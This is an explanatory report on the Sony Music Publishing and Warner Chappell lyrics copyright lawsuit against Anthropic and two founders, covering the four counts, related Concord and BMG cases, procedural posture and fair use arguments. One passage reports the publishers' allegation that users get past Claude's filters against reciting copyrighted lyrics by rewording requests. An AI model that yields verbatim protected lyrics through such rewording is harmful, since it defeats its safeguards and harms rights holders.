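# Anthropic's response to the Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell copyright lawsuit

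## What Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell accuse Anthropic of

On August 28, 2026, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, the song-publishing arms of Sony Music and Warner Music, sued Anthropic in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic makes Claude, a series of large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then answer questions and write on request. The publishers also sued two of Anthropic's founders personally, chief executive Dario Amodei and technical staff member Benjamin Mann. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Anthropic copied their lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries, websites and printed books, trained Claude on the copies, and now sells a service that gives users the lyrics. These are all allegations, apart from some facts about pirated books that another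 judge has already found.

The plaintiffs are thirty-five companies, twenty-four in the Sony group and eleven in the Warner group. Many carry the names of older catalogs, such as EMI, Jobete (Motown's publisher) and Gene Autry's company. A music publisher acquires rights in songs from songwriters, licenses those rights to others, and shares the income with the writers. The plaintiffs say they own or control rights in millions of songs.

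### Compositions, licenses and fair use

A song has one copyright for the composition, meaning its words and notes, and a separate one for each recording, which a record label usually owns. Many singers have recorded Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah", but anyone who wants to print the words has to deal with the publisher of the composition. An AI company can therefore face several lawsuits over one song, as Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) points out. Sony and Warner's publishing arms are suing only over compositions, and most of the argument is about lyrics because Claude answers in text.

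Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a composition several exclusive rights. Four matter in this case: the rights to reproduce the work, to prepare derivative works (such as a translation or a rewritten version), to distribute copies to the public, and to display the work publicly. The rights are separate, so a single act can infringe more than one.

A license is the owner's permission to do one of these things on agreed terms, usually for money, and it covers only what those terms allow. Lyric sites such as Musixmatch and LyricFind pay to display lyrics and typically share some of their advertising revenue. The publishers rely heavily on the limits of such licenses, arguing that a license to display lyrics to readers does not permit an AI company to copy them in bulk for training. They add that they have licensed songs to several AI companies and that Anthropic never asked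 for a license.

US law does permit some copying without a license. The exception that matters most for AI is fair use, and it works as a defense: once the owner has shown ownership and copying, the defendant has to prove that the copying was fair. A court weighs four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose;
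2. the nature of the copyrighted work, where creative writing such as a lyric gets more protection than a factual text;
3. how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

No single factor decides fair use, and a judge can reach different answers for different copies of the same work. Judge William Alsup did so in *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the main ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors. According to his own summary, quoted by Sookman (2025), training Claude on books and scanning print books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but Anthropic had no right to add pirated copies to its permanent library. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic then settled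 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. A second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and *Anthropic Settlement Update* (Writer Beware, 2026) lists three notices of appeal in August, two of them from law firms unhappy about fees.

The publishers wrote their complaint with those results in mind. It opens with piracy, the issue on which Anthropic had lost, and includes a section on AI-written lyrics crowding out human ones. Complete Music Update's *The Sony and Warner music publishers finally get round to suing Anthropic* (2026) traces that section to a lawsuit that authors brought against Meta. The judge in that case accepted Meta's fair use defense but thought better evidence of such crowding out could have defeated it.

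### Four counts and two lists of songs

A count is a separate legal claim, with its own elements to prove. The publishers bring four.

| Count | Defendants | Alleged conduct | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | Downloading pirated books with lyrics and sheet music in them, and uploading pieces to other users | Exhibit A |
| II. Contributory infringement by torrenting | Amodei, Mann | Directing and approving torrenting by others | Exhibit A |
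| III. Direct infringement | Anthropic | Scraping websites, downloading datasets, scanning books, training models, producing output | Exhibit B |
| IV. Removal of copyright management information | Anthropic | Stripping titles, credits and notices from lyrics | Exhibit B |

Torrenting means downloading through BitTorrent, a protocol that splits a file into pieces that users exchange. Someone downloading a file normally uploads the pieces they already have while the rest arrive. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music therefore plead two violations for each book, reproduction for the download and distribution for the upload. They allege that Mann downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, in June 2021, and that other employees downloaded at least two million more from another, Pirate Library Mirror, in July 2022. Both figures come from the findings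 in *Bartz*, as Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026) notes.

The publishers' new claim is that Anthropic obtained songbooks from the two libraries. They rely on the libraries' catalogs, which list titles, authors and ISBNs, and they name books such as *Best of Taylor Swift Songbook* and a volume of complete Beatles scores. A catalog entry identifies a book but not exactly which songs it contains, so proof song by song will probably require the files themselves, which the publishers allege Anthropic still has.

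Count II alleges contributory infringement, which means knowingly inducing or materially helping someone else to infringe. The publishers allege that Amodei approved Mann's download in 2021, that both men directed the employees who did the same in 2022, and that both knew the sources were illegal. To show that they knew, the publishers quote internal messages from the *Bartz* record.

Count III is much broader. In it, the publishers accuse Anthropic of seven acts: scraping lyrics from websites, downloading datasets compiled by others, scanning and destroying second-hand books, training both public and unreleased models, generating lyrics word for word or nearly so, generating derivatives of existing lyrics, and generating new lyrics that compete with existing ones.

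These claims are not equally strong. Judge Alsup ruled that scanning purchased books was fair use, and although his ruling does not bind other district judges, it gives Anthropic an obvious starting point for its defense. The claim about competing lyrics has a different problem, because copyright does not protect owners from competition or give anyone ownership of a style. A new lyric infringes only if it takes protected expression from an old one. The allegation is probably more useful to the publishers as evidence of market harm, under the fourth fair use factor, than as a claim of infringement.

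Count IV rests on section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which protects copyright management information (CMI), meaning the titles, songwriter credits, owner names and copyright notices attached to a work. It prohibits intentionally removing CMI without authority, or distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it. In both cases, the person must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will bring about, assist or hide infringement. The publishers allege that Anthropic regarded credits and notices as junk text and also that it wanted to conceal its copying, a motive that fits the statute much better.

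The complaint's two exhibits separate the torrenting claims from the other claims. Exhibit A lists hundreds of songs that the publishers have matched to torrented books, among them "Livin' On a Prayer", "September" and "Hallelujah". Exhibit B lists tens of thousands of songs, and the publishers say Anthropic trained Claude on all of them and removed their copyright management information (CMI). The body of the complaint does not identify any named song as part of Exhibit B, but it does name songs whose lyrics the publishers say Claude has given to users, such as "Uptown Funk" and "We Belong Together".

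A court can award statutory damages for each work infringed, so the length of the lists affects the potential damages. The publishers say both lists are samples, and they plan to ask the court for permission to add more.

### One lyric, from website to chatbot

The publishers piece the route together from research papers, unsealed court documents and Claude's answers, but they do not document every step for any single song. The route is easiest to follow with one lyric, such as "Uptown Funk", which the publishers partly own.

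A lyric site displays a song's lyrics with the title, the songwriters' names and a copyright notice. The site has paid for a license to show the lyrics, so none of the lawsuit's counts applies at this stage.

Next, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves their contents) copies the page. Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot, and the publishers allege that the company scraped Musixmatch and LyricFind in breach of those sites' terms. They also allege that Anthropic downloaded Common Crawl, an archive of web pages whose earliest version dates from 2013 and which includes pages from the same sites. In that case, Anthropic copied a copy that someone else had made. Count III applies either way, because Anthropic has reproduced the lyric without a license.

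The publishers' claims also cover a dataset called The Pile, which contains captions that people wrote for 173,651 YouTube videos. The publishers say official music videos are among them. The Pile also contains Books3, a collection of pirated books, some of them songbooks. Anthropic has acknowledged using The Pile, and Alsup found that Mann downloaded Books3 separately in 2021. The publishers placed these datasets under Count III and limited Count I to the two pirate libraries.

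After collecting web pages, engineers clean them with an extraction tool that keeps the main text and discards menus, advertisements and footers. On a lyric page, the discarded material can include the copyright notice, the owner's name and the credits. Count IV concerns the removal of this information. Count III also applies, because the cleaned lyric is another unlicensed copy.

Anthropic then trains the model with software that splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), converts them into numbers, and adjusts the model's internal values until it predicts the next token well. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music describe this as encoding lyrics into Claude's memory. That makes training sound more like storing documents than it is, but models do memorize some passages, and the publishers quote an Anthropic employee who wrote that large models "memorize A LOT". Count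 III covers the copies made for training. The publishers say it applies again to each release, from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, because Anthropic assembles a new body of text every time.

During finetuning, a later stage of training, people compare the model's answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. The publishers' strongest evidence about this stage is a dataset that Anthropic made public. By the publishers' account, a reviewer in one exchange chose an answer that gave the words of "Hallelujah" correctly over one that got them wrong. They conclude that Anthropic deliberately trained Claude to recite lyrics. Their evidence that this was deliberate is weaker than their evidence that it happened, because the instructions they quote told workers to ask for song suggestions or rewritten text, not for the words of existing songs.

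Finally, the publishers object to Claude's output, the text it returns to a user. If someone asks for the lyrics to "Uptown Funk" and Claude supplies them, Count III covers that copy as a reproduction and a display, and Count IV applies again if Claude leaves out the title or credits. The publishers take their examples from court filings in an older lyrics lawsuit, where they found answers to outside users containing verbatim lyrics to six songs they partly own, including "Redbone" and "California Gurls". Anthropic has since added guardrails, filters meant to stop Claude from reciting copyrighted text, but the publishers allege that a user can get past them by rewording the request.

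A song can also reach Anthropic in a pirated songbook rather than through a website. Count I then applies as soon as the file is downloaded, and Count II applies to whoever ordered the download, even if no model ever trains on the file. Anthropic denies training its commercial models on the books from the two pirate libraries. The publishers reply that at least one commercial Claude model was trained on text written by a research model that had trained on those books. They could lose that argument and still win on Count I, because they treat the download alone as infringement.

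### The other lyric suits against Anthropic

Other copyright holders had been suing Anthropic for almost three years when Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed their lawsuit. The song counts below come mainly from Music Business Worldwide and the plaintiffs' filings.

- **October 2023, *Concord I*.** Universal, Concord and ABKCO, three other music publishers, sue in Nashville over 499 songs. The case later moves to California.
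- **January 2026, *Concord II*.** The same group sues again, this time naming Amodei and Mann as well, over 714 torrented songs and 20,517 songs used in training and output.
- **March 2026, the BMG case.** BMG sues Anthropic alone, over 493 songs.
- **August 17, 2026, Round Hill.** This independent publisher attaches a sample of 500 works and pleads torrenting, scraping and removal of CMI, as summarized in PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music sues Anthropic* (2026).
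- **August 28, 2026.** Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue.
- **October 21, 2026, Reservoir.** Another independent sues over 853 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026).

In Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the Universal group says that it learned of the torrenting only in July 2025, through *Bartz*, and tried to add it to *Concord I*. Anthropic objected that torrenting had nothing to do with the existing claims and would transform the case. The judge sided with Anthropic, so the group filed a second suit, *Concord II*.

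The Sony and Warner suit most resembles that second suit, *Concord II*. Hong (2026) reports in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* that the same law firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, brought *Concord I*, *Concord II* and the new case, while BMG and Round Hill hired other lawyers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, found the new complaint quite similar to the one in *Concord II* and expected the court to move the case to Judge Eumi Lee, who has both *Concord* cases and BMG's. An Anthropic spokesperson told Hong that the lawyers were recycling old allegations.

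Both complaints have a short Exhibit A listing torrented songs and a very long Exhibit B listing songs used in training, and both name the same two founders. "Eye of the Tiger" and "California Gurls" appear in both complaints, presumably because co-writers of a song often sign with different publishers.

Anthropic's arguments in *Concord II* are therefore the best available guide to how it may defend the newer case. They have already had some success. A federal judge in California dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei with leave to amend, so the plaintiffs may revise and refile them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

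Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs originally claimed that Anthropic was also liable for infringement by Claude's users, and BMG made the same claim in its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). Sony and Warner left that claim out. They treat every lyric that Claude returns as Anthropic's own copy.

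## What Anthropic has said and filed, and where the case stands

Anthropic has responded to Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell in the press but not yet in court, as far as news coverage up to early December 2026 shows. Its known court filings about song lyrics are from the older lawsuits. In 2026, it responded to two of those in much the same way, first asking the judge to dismiss some claims and leaving the rest for later. A judge ruled on the first of these requests on November 4.

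### What Anthropic told reporters

The publishers filed the lawsuit late on a Friday. The next day, Axios reported that Anthropic was not immediately available to comment. On Monday, August 31, Anthropic, Sony Music and Warner Music did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to the Reuters story published in Claims Journal, *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026).

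In a Fortune article published early on September 1, Anthropic said it would defend itself "robustly". A spokesperson said the suit was the third from the same lawyers, "recycling allegations from cases already before the courts". The company also said that "training generative AI models is a transformative fair use" and that the court in *Bartz* had held the same.

The count of three is right, and "recycling" is partly fair, because the complaint closely follows *Concord II*. But the similarity is no defense. Sony's and Warner's companies are suing over their own copyrights, and an owner doesn't lose a claim because a competitor sued first over similar conduct.

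The remark about *Bartz* is accurate on training but omits that Judge Alsup refused to excuse the pirated copies Anthropic kept in its library. Counts I and II are about how Anthropic got those copies. Apart from a general denial, the company's statements quoted in Fortune don't address torrenting or the two founders. That may just be caution, because the publishers could use a spokesperson's remarks about the downloads in court.

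Anthropic had already made a version of the recycling argument to Judge Eumi Lee. On March 10, 2026, it asked her to pause *Concord II* until she had resolved the key issues in *Concord I*, arguing that the Universal group was asserting the "same infringement theories already being litigated" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit*, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic had argued that the torrenting claims were too different to add to *Concord I*, and on October 8 of that year the judge refused to add them, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). The two arguments don't quite contradict each other, because *Concord II* repeats the older theories as well as adding torrenting.

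In her April 24 *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Lee refused an indefinite pause. She wrote that *Concord II* raised claims that the first case did not, and that a long wait was more likely to delay the resolution of all the cases than to speed it up. The Sony and Warner suit contains similar torrenting claims, so Anthropic would probably meet the same objection if it asked her to pause this one.

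### The docket of case 5:26-cv-09217

The docket opens with the 48-page complaint, which Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music filed in the court's San Jose division. The case number on it doesn't yet include a judge's initials, which the clerk adds after assigning a judge. (The older lyric cases carry the letters EKL, for Eumi K. Lee.)

One hint about the first assignment is a photograph of Judge Edward M. Chen that the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, ran with *Music publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating lyrics to train Claude* (Daily Journal, 2026). Chen works in San Francisco, but the district spreads intellectual property cases across its courthouses, so a case filed in San Jose could easily have gone to him. The caption gives only his name and title, so the photograph doesn't confirm that he was assigned the case.

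News coverage up to early December does not mention the transfer to Judge Lee that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World predicted. It also does not mention a date of service, waiver of service, extension, stay, answer or motion to dismiss. This is weak evidence that the docket has no such entries, because reporters seldom write about routine ones such as a waiver or an agreed extension.

### When a response is due

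Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a defendant normally has 21 days to respond after the plaintiffs serve, or formally deliver, the complaint and a summons. If a defendant agrees to the plaintiffs' request to waive formal service, the defendant has 60 days from the date of the request. Waiver saves the plaintiffs the expense of service and gives the defendant more time. Anthropic, Amodei and Mann each have a separate deadline, though defendants in this position often arrange to respond on the same day.

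Without a service date, Anthropic's deadline to respond could vary by months. If the publishers had served Anthropic on Monday, August 31, its response would have been due on September 21. If they had instead asked it that day to waive service, the deadline would have been October 30. But the publishers had about 90 days to serve the complaint, until the end of November, and service that late would put the deadline in the second half of December. The parties can also agree to a later date without asking the judge, as long as the change doesn't affect a date the court has already set.

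Anthropic took much longer than 60 days to respond in the other 2026 suits. The Universal group filed *Concord II* on January 28, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026), and Anthropic moved to dismiss on August 3, just over six months later. BMG sued in March and had amended its complaint by the time Anthropic filed its motion in October. A court-ordered pause in the spring accounts for part of both delays. A case with no response three months after filing would not be unusual.

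### Answering the complaint or attacking it

A defendant can respond in two main ways. One is to file an answer, in which the defendant admits or denies each allegation, or says it lacks the knowledge to do either, and sets out its defenses, including fair use. Parts of an answer would be awkward for Anthropic. For instance, the publishers allege that the company downloaded particular songbooks and still has the files, and Anthropic would have to take a formal position on that.

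A defendant files a motion to dismiss before its answer, and the motion postpones the answer, normally until two weeks after the judge rules. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would violate the law. Fair use rarely succeeds at this stage because it depends on evidence, such as the effect on the market for lyrics. A company whose main defense is fair use therefore has good reason to save it for summary judgment and use the early motion to remove weaker claims.

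On August 3, Anthropic moved to dismiss part of *Concord II*. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports that the motion covers two claims, one over Claude's output and one over copyright management information (CMI). Amodei filed a separate motion to dismiss the claim that he had infringed directly by torrenting. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) notes that he did not seek to dismiss the contributory claim against him. Neither motion sought to dismiss any claim against Mann.

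Each of these claims has a counterpart in the Sony and Warner complaint:

| Claim in *Concord II* | Challenged on August 3? | Counterpart in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic torrented books containing songs | No | Count I |
| Amodei infringed directly by torrenting | Yes, by Amodei | Count I |
| Amodei contributed to torrenting by others | No | Count II |
| Anthropic copied lyrics to train Claude | No | Count III |
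| Claude's output infringes | Yes, by Anthropic | Count III |
| Anthropic removed CMI | Yes, by Anthropic | Count IV |

A "no" in the middle column doesn't mean that Anthropic admits the claim. Anthropic disputes the torrenting and training claims too, but it has to fight them with evidence. A partial motion leaves the other claims in place, and the two sides can keep exchanging documents about them while the judge decides the motion. Most federal courts also let a defendant that files one postpone its answer to the whole complaint, including the parts the motion doesn't challenge.

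The Universal group filed its opposition on August 31, the first working day after its law firm sued on behalf of Sony and Warner. The group called Anthropic's arguments "thin challenges", as quoted in Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

On October 13, Anthropic filed a 16-page motion in the BMG case that again sought to dismiss claims about output and CMI. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) describes a narrower request on output than in *Concord II*. BMG had included six examples of lyrics from Claude, so Anthropic asked the judge to dismiss only the part of the output claim about models released after October 2023. Anthropic again did not challenge the claims about copying for training. There were no personal claims to challenge because BMG had not sued either founder.

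If Anthropic follows the same plan against Sony and Warner, its first motion will challenge Count IV, the part of Count III about output, and the part of Count I against Amodei. Even if Anthropic won that motion completely, the publishers would keep their torrenting claim against the company, their contributory claims against both founders, and their claims about training.

In October 2025, Judge Lee rejected much of Anthropic's motion to dismiss in *Concord I*, according to Music Business Worldwide. Anthropic had more success with its 2026 motion in *Concord II*.

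### The November 4 ruling

Judge Lee was due to hear both *Concord II* motions on November 4. That day, according to Law360, a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei and gave the Universal group permission to amend its complaint.

It is very unlikely that the judge dismissed the whole suit. The motions challenged only the direct torrenting claim against Amodei, the output claim and the CMI claim, and judges seldom dismiss more than defendants ask them to. Law360's summary could suggest a broader dismissal because it describes the dismissed claims as allegations that the defendants "ripped off lyrics from over 20,000 songs".

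Amodei's motion challenged only the direct claim against him, so if he won anything, that claim was dismissed. Anthropic challenged two claims and apparently won on at least one, but Law360's summary doesn't identify which. The claims that neither motion challenged, including those over the company's torrenting and its copying for training, should still be pending.

Anthropic had asked Judge Lee to dismiss the output claim "with prejudice", meaning for good, arguing that the Universal group had been through several versions of its complaint without producing one example. The judge gave permission to amend, so if the output claim was among those dismissed, its dismissal seems not to be final. News coverage up to early December mentions neither an amended complaint nor a further ruling.

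The timing helps Sony and Warner because their lawyers can study the *Concord II* ruling before any judge assesses their complaint. They are not parties to that case, so the ruling doesn't bind them. If Anthropic files a motion to dismiss, the publishers have 21 days to amend their complaint once without permission, assuming they haven't already used that right. They also start from a better position on output than the Universal group did, because their complaint already cites answers containing lyrics to six of their songs.

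### What would change if Judge Lee took the case

Under the district's rules, cases are related if they concern substantially the same parties, property, transaction or event, and if separate judges would probably duplicate work or reach conflicting results. A party files the request to relate cases in the oldest one, and that case's judge decides. The first sign that the Sony and Warner suit is moving may therefore appear on the docket of *Concord I*.

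By April 2026, Judge Lee had related both *Concord II* and the BMG case to *Concord I*. Related cases keep their own numbers, complaints and schedules instead of being merged, but one judge handles them all and can coordinate them. Judge Lee's April 24 order is a good example of how this works.

The judge began by pausing all three cases for about 90 days, with some exceptions, and setting new dates for each. The Universal group had just asked to drop two claims from *Concord I* that Anthropic was liable for infringement by Claude's users. *Concord II* contained a nearly identical version of one of them, so she told the parties to discuss withdrawing that as well. Four months later, the same lawyers left it out of the Sony and Warner complaint.

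She was also worried about the size of *Concord II*, which involves more than 20,000 songs. She asked the parties whether they could litigate a representative group first and put off the others, as courts do with "bellwether" cases, whose results guide the rest. The same question would come up for the tens of thousands of songs in the publishers' Exhibit B. A sample would make the case manageable, but the parties would fight over which songs to include, since each side would want the ones that suit its argument.

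Disputes over song ownership could also complicate the case. BMG's songs overlap with those in both *Concord* cases, and Anthropic had suggested that the different groups of plaintiffs might disagree about who owns what. Judge Lee ordered all the parties to report on this and asked whether she could rule on summary judgment in *Concord I* before any such disputes were settled. Sony and Warner would add two more large catalogs whose ownership might be disputed. Overlaps such as "Eye of the Tiger" may be harmless, because shared ownership is normal in music, but Anthropic has an interest in not paying twice for the same share of a song.

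The argument for a transfer looks strong. The Sony and Warner suit has the same defendants as *Concord II* and much the same alleged conduct. The plaintiffs are different, but BMG was also a different plaintiff, and Judge Lee still related that case.

### The fair use decision still to come

The most important pending decision for Sony and Warner is in *Concord I*. The Universal group asked for partial summary judgment on March 23, 2026, and Anthropic replied in April with its own motion, asking for a ruling that its use was fair and that it did not infringe. The briefing calendar in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists briefs from music and publishing groups on one side and technology groups and copyright professors on the other. (The blog's author discloses that he helped with one of the professors' briefs for Anthropic, which is worth knowing when reading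 his forecasts.)

On September 16, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of CMI claims over an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*. Anthropic brought the decision to Judge Lee's attention the next day to support its case, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

Judge Lee heard both sides in San Jose on October 21 but did not rule, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at another hearing on October 30. Judges often press hardest on arguments they are seriously considering, so the remark is a poor predictor of the result.

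A final judgment in *Concord I* might bind Anthropic in the Sony and Warner case, because courts sometimes let a new plaintiff rely on a ruling on an issue that the defendant has already argued and lost. Anthropic would resist this with some reason, since fair use depends partly on the particular works and their markets. The judgment would not bind Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, who have had no chance to argue in *Concord I*. In practice, if the same judge has both cases, her view of training on lyrics in the first will carry great weight in the second, whichever side it favors.

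The dates below are the ones that bear most directly on the Sony and Warner suit.

| Date | Case | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2025 | *Concord I* | Judge refuses to add torrenting claims | PayAuthors |
| January 28, 2026 | *Concord II* | Universal group files a second suit, naming Amodei and Mann | Bloomberg Law |
| March 10, 2026 | *Concord II* | Anthropic asks for a pause | Bloomberg Law |
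| March 23, 2026 | *Concord I* | Universal group seeks partial summary judgment | ChatGPT Is Eating the World |
| April 24, 2026 | All three | Judge Lee orders a temporary pause and refuses an indefinite one in *Concord II* | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| August 3, 2026 | *Concord II* | Anthropic and Amodei file partial motions to dismiss | PayAuthors |
| September 17, 2026 | *Concord I* | Anthropic cites *Doe v. GitHub* | PayAuthors |
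| October 13, 2026 | BMG case | Anthropic files a partial motion to dismiss | PayAuthors |
| October 21, 2026 | *Concord I* | Summary judgment hearing, no ruling | EconoTimes |
| October 30, 2026 | *Concord I* | Further hearing on fair use | Law360 |
| November 4, 2026 | *Concord II* | Judge dismisses claims against Anthropic and Amodei, with leave to amend | Law360 |
| February 24, 2027 | BMG case | Date set for the hearing on Anthropic's motion | PayAuthors |

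## The fair use defense for training Claude on lyrics

Fair use is Anthropic's main defense to the claim that it infringed copyright by training Claude on lyrics. Anthropic made its fullest argument for it in *Concord I*, in an April 20, 2026 cross-motion for summary judgment that responded to the Universal group's March 23 motion. The group replied on August 17. The training claims in the Sony and Warner suit are nearly the same, and judging by Anthropic's press statements, its defense is too.

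The training claim depends almost entirely on fair use, because neither side seriously disputes the copying. The Universal group says Anthropic copied the lyrics of all 499 songs in the case to train Claude, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says it trained Claude on those lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

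The group also wants a ruling on the lyrics in Claude's answers, and says Anthropic has no fair use defense for them. It quotes Amodei's testimony that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because doing so is illegal. The testimony hurts Anthropic on output but does little for the training claim, since a company can believe that a model may be trained on lyrics but shouldn't reproduce them.

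### Why Anthropic copied the lyrics

The first fair use factor is the purpose of the copying. Anthropic compares training to the way "a human learns from reading and re-reading books, poems, stories, lyrics", according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). The training leaves Claude able to "reason, explain, code and create". People sing and read lyrics, whereas Anthropic says it used them to "help Claude understand human language", PYMNTS reported. On that account, the use is transformative because the two purposes have little in common.

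Anthropic also plays down its interest in lyrics. It says they arrived with the rest of the text it collected from the web. In a reply filed on September 8, it argued that any single piece of training data has a marginal effect and that it collected lyrics "only as a byproduct", according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). (That reply probably belongs to *Concord II*, because it came eight days after the group's opposition there and makes the same complaint about missing examples of output.)

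The Universal group relies on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that a new style or meaning wasn't enough to make this use transformative, because both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. When two uses have much the same purpose and the later one is commercial, the first fair use factor will probably count against the copier, unless the copier has another justification.

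Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) applies this test to lyrics alone rather than to everything in Claude's training data. The group says Anthropic trained Claude to supply lyrics on request, as licensed lyric sites do. It compares Claude's altered and combined lyrics to unlicensed remixes. It also argues that Claude's new lyrics serve the same purpose as human ones. For example, an advertiser who needs a jingle could ask Claude for one instead of paying a songwriter. The group adds that nobody has produced evidence that training on its lyrics helped Claude write code or interpret radiology images.

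PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarizes the group's August argument that Anthropic has no justification under *Warhol* for copying these lyrics if, as it says, it has no particular need for them. If Anthropic didn't especially want the lyrics, it has trouble explaining why it took them without paying, but if it wanted them so that Claude could recite them, its purpose looks like that of the lyric sites.

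Older cases give the argument some support. The rap group 2 Live Crew had to borrow recognizable parts of "Oh, Pretty Woman" to make fun of the song. In the 1990s, the Ninth Circuit let a video game company copy rivals' programs because it had no other way to study the parts that copyright doesn't protect. Anthropic can say only that it needed a great deal of varied text, while both of those defendants could explain why they needed the particular works they copied.

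But *Warhol* mainly requires a separate justification when the two purposes overlap. If Judge Lee accepts that teaching a model language is a different purpose from supplying lyrics, Anthropic's lack of a special need for lyrics matters much less. The argument from lack of special need would also defeat the fair use defense for almost every book, article and web page, because a model trained on billions of works doesn't need any one of them. A judge who accepted it would be disagreeing with both of the main 2025 rulings on training.

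Two judges in the same federal district issued those rulings two days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup found Anthropic's training on books highly transformative. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the purpose of the training highly transformative. Alsup accepted the comparison with human learning, but Chhabria rejected it because a person who learns to write from books can't produce countless competing works in moments. The Authors Guild agrees with Chhabria on this point.

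Both rulings help Anthropic on the first factor. The Universal group replies that neither set of authors had shown that users received infringing text from the model, and that both judges considered training on text in general rather than why each company wanted the plaintiffs' works. It also says Alsup ignored the commercial nature of training and Chhabria mentioned it but gave it no weight. That criticism is fair after *Warhol*, though a commercial motive alone seldom defeats a fair use defense when a judge finds the use highly transformative.

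Much of the fair use defense depends on how broadly Judge Lee describes the purpose of the training. Claude learned songs in the same training run in which it learned to explain idioms and write software. A broad description, such as "teaching a model language", favors Anthropic, while a narrow one, such as "building a service that answers requests for lyrics", favors the Universal group. There is evidence for both.

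### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor, the nature of the work, favors music publishers. The Ninth Circuit said in *Leadsinger v. BMG*, a 2008 case about karaoke machines, that lyrics "fall within the core of copyright protection". AI developers usually respond that models learn from patterns of language, which nobody owns. They also argue, correctly, that this factor rarely decides a case. Alsup and Chhabria both counted it against the AI company but still found training to be fair use.

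The third factor is the amount copied, and the Universal group says Anthropic copied all or nearly all of each lyric. Copying a whole work usually weighs against fair use, but courts ask whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose. Anthropic has argued in its copyright litigation that training requires entire works. Alsup accepted this argument, and Chhabria also counted the third factor in Meta's favor.

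The group's point about need could also matter here, because if Anthropic could have built Claude without these lyrics, it is harder to argue that copying each one in full was reasonable. Anthropic would presumably answer that its purpose requires a large body of complete texts, and that removing lyrics line by line would make no more sense than removing recipes.

Lyrics are also shorter than books. Experts on both sides in *Kadrey* agreed that Meta's models could reproduce no more than 50 words from the authors' books, according to Best Lawyers. Fifty words are a trivial part of a 100,000-word novel but about a sixth of a 300-word lyric. A model that memorizes the occasional paragraph can therefore reproduce most of a song, and a judge who considers how much of the work reaches the public will find that harder to excuse.

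### What counts as market harm

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work, and the two sides disagree most about it. The Universal group describes three kinds of harm:

- **Substitution.** Claude gives a user the lyrics to an existing song, and the user doesn't visit a licensed source.
- **Lost training fees.** Anthropic trains on lyrics without paying for a license to do so.
- **Dilution.** Claude writes new lyrics that copy no particular song but compete with human songwriters' work.

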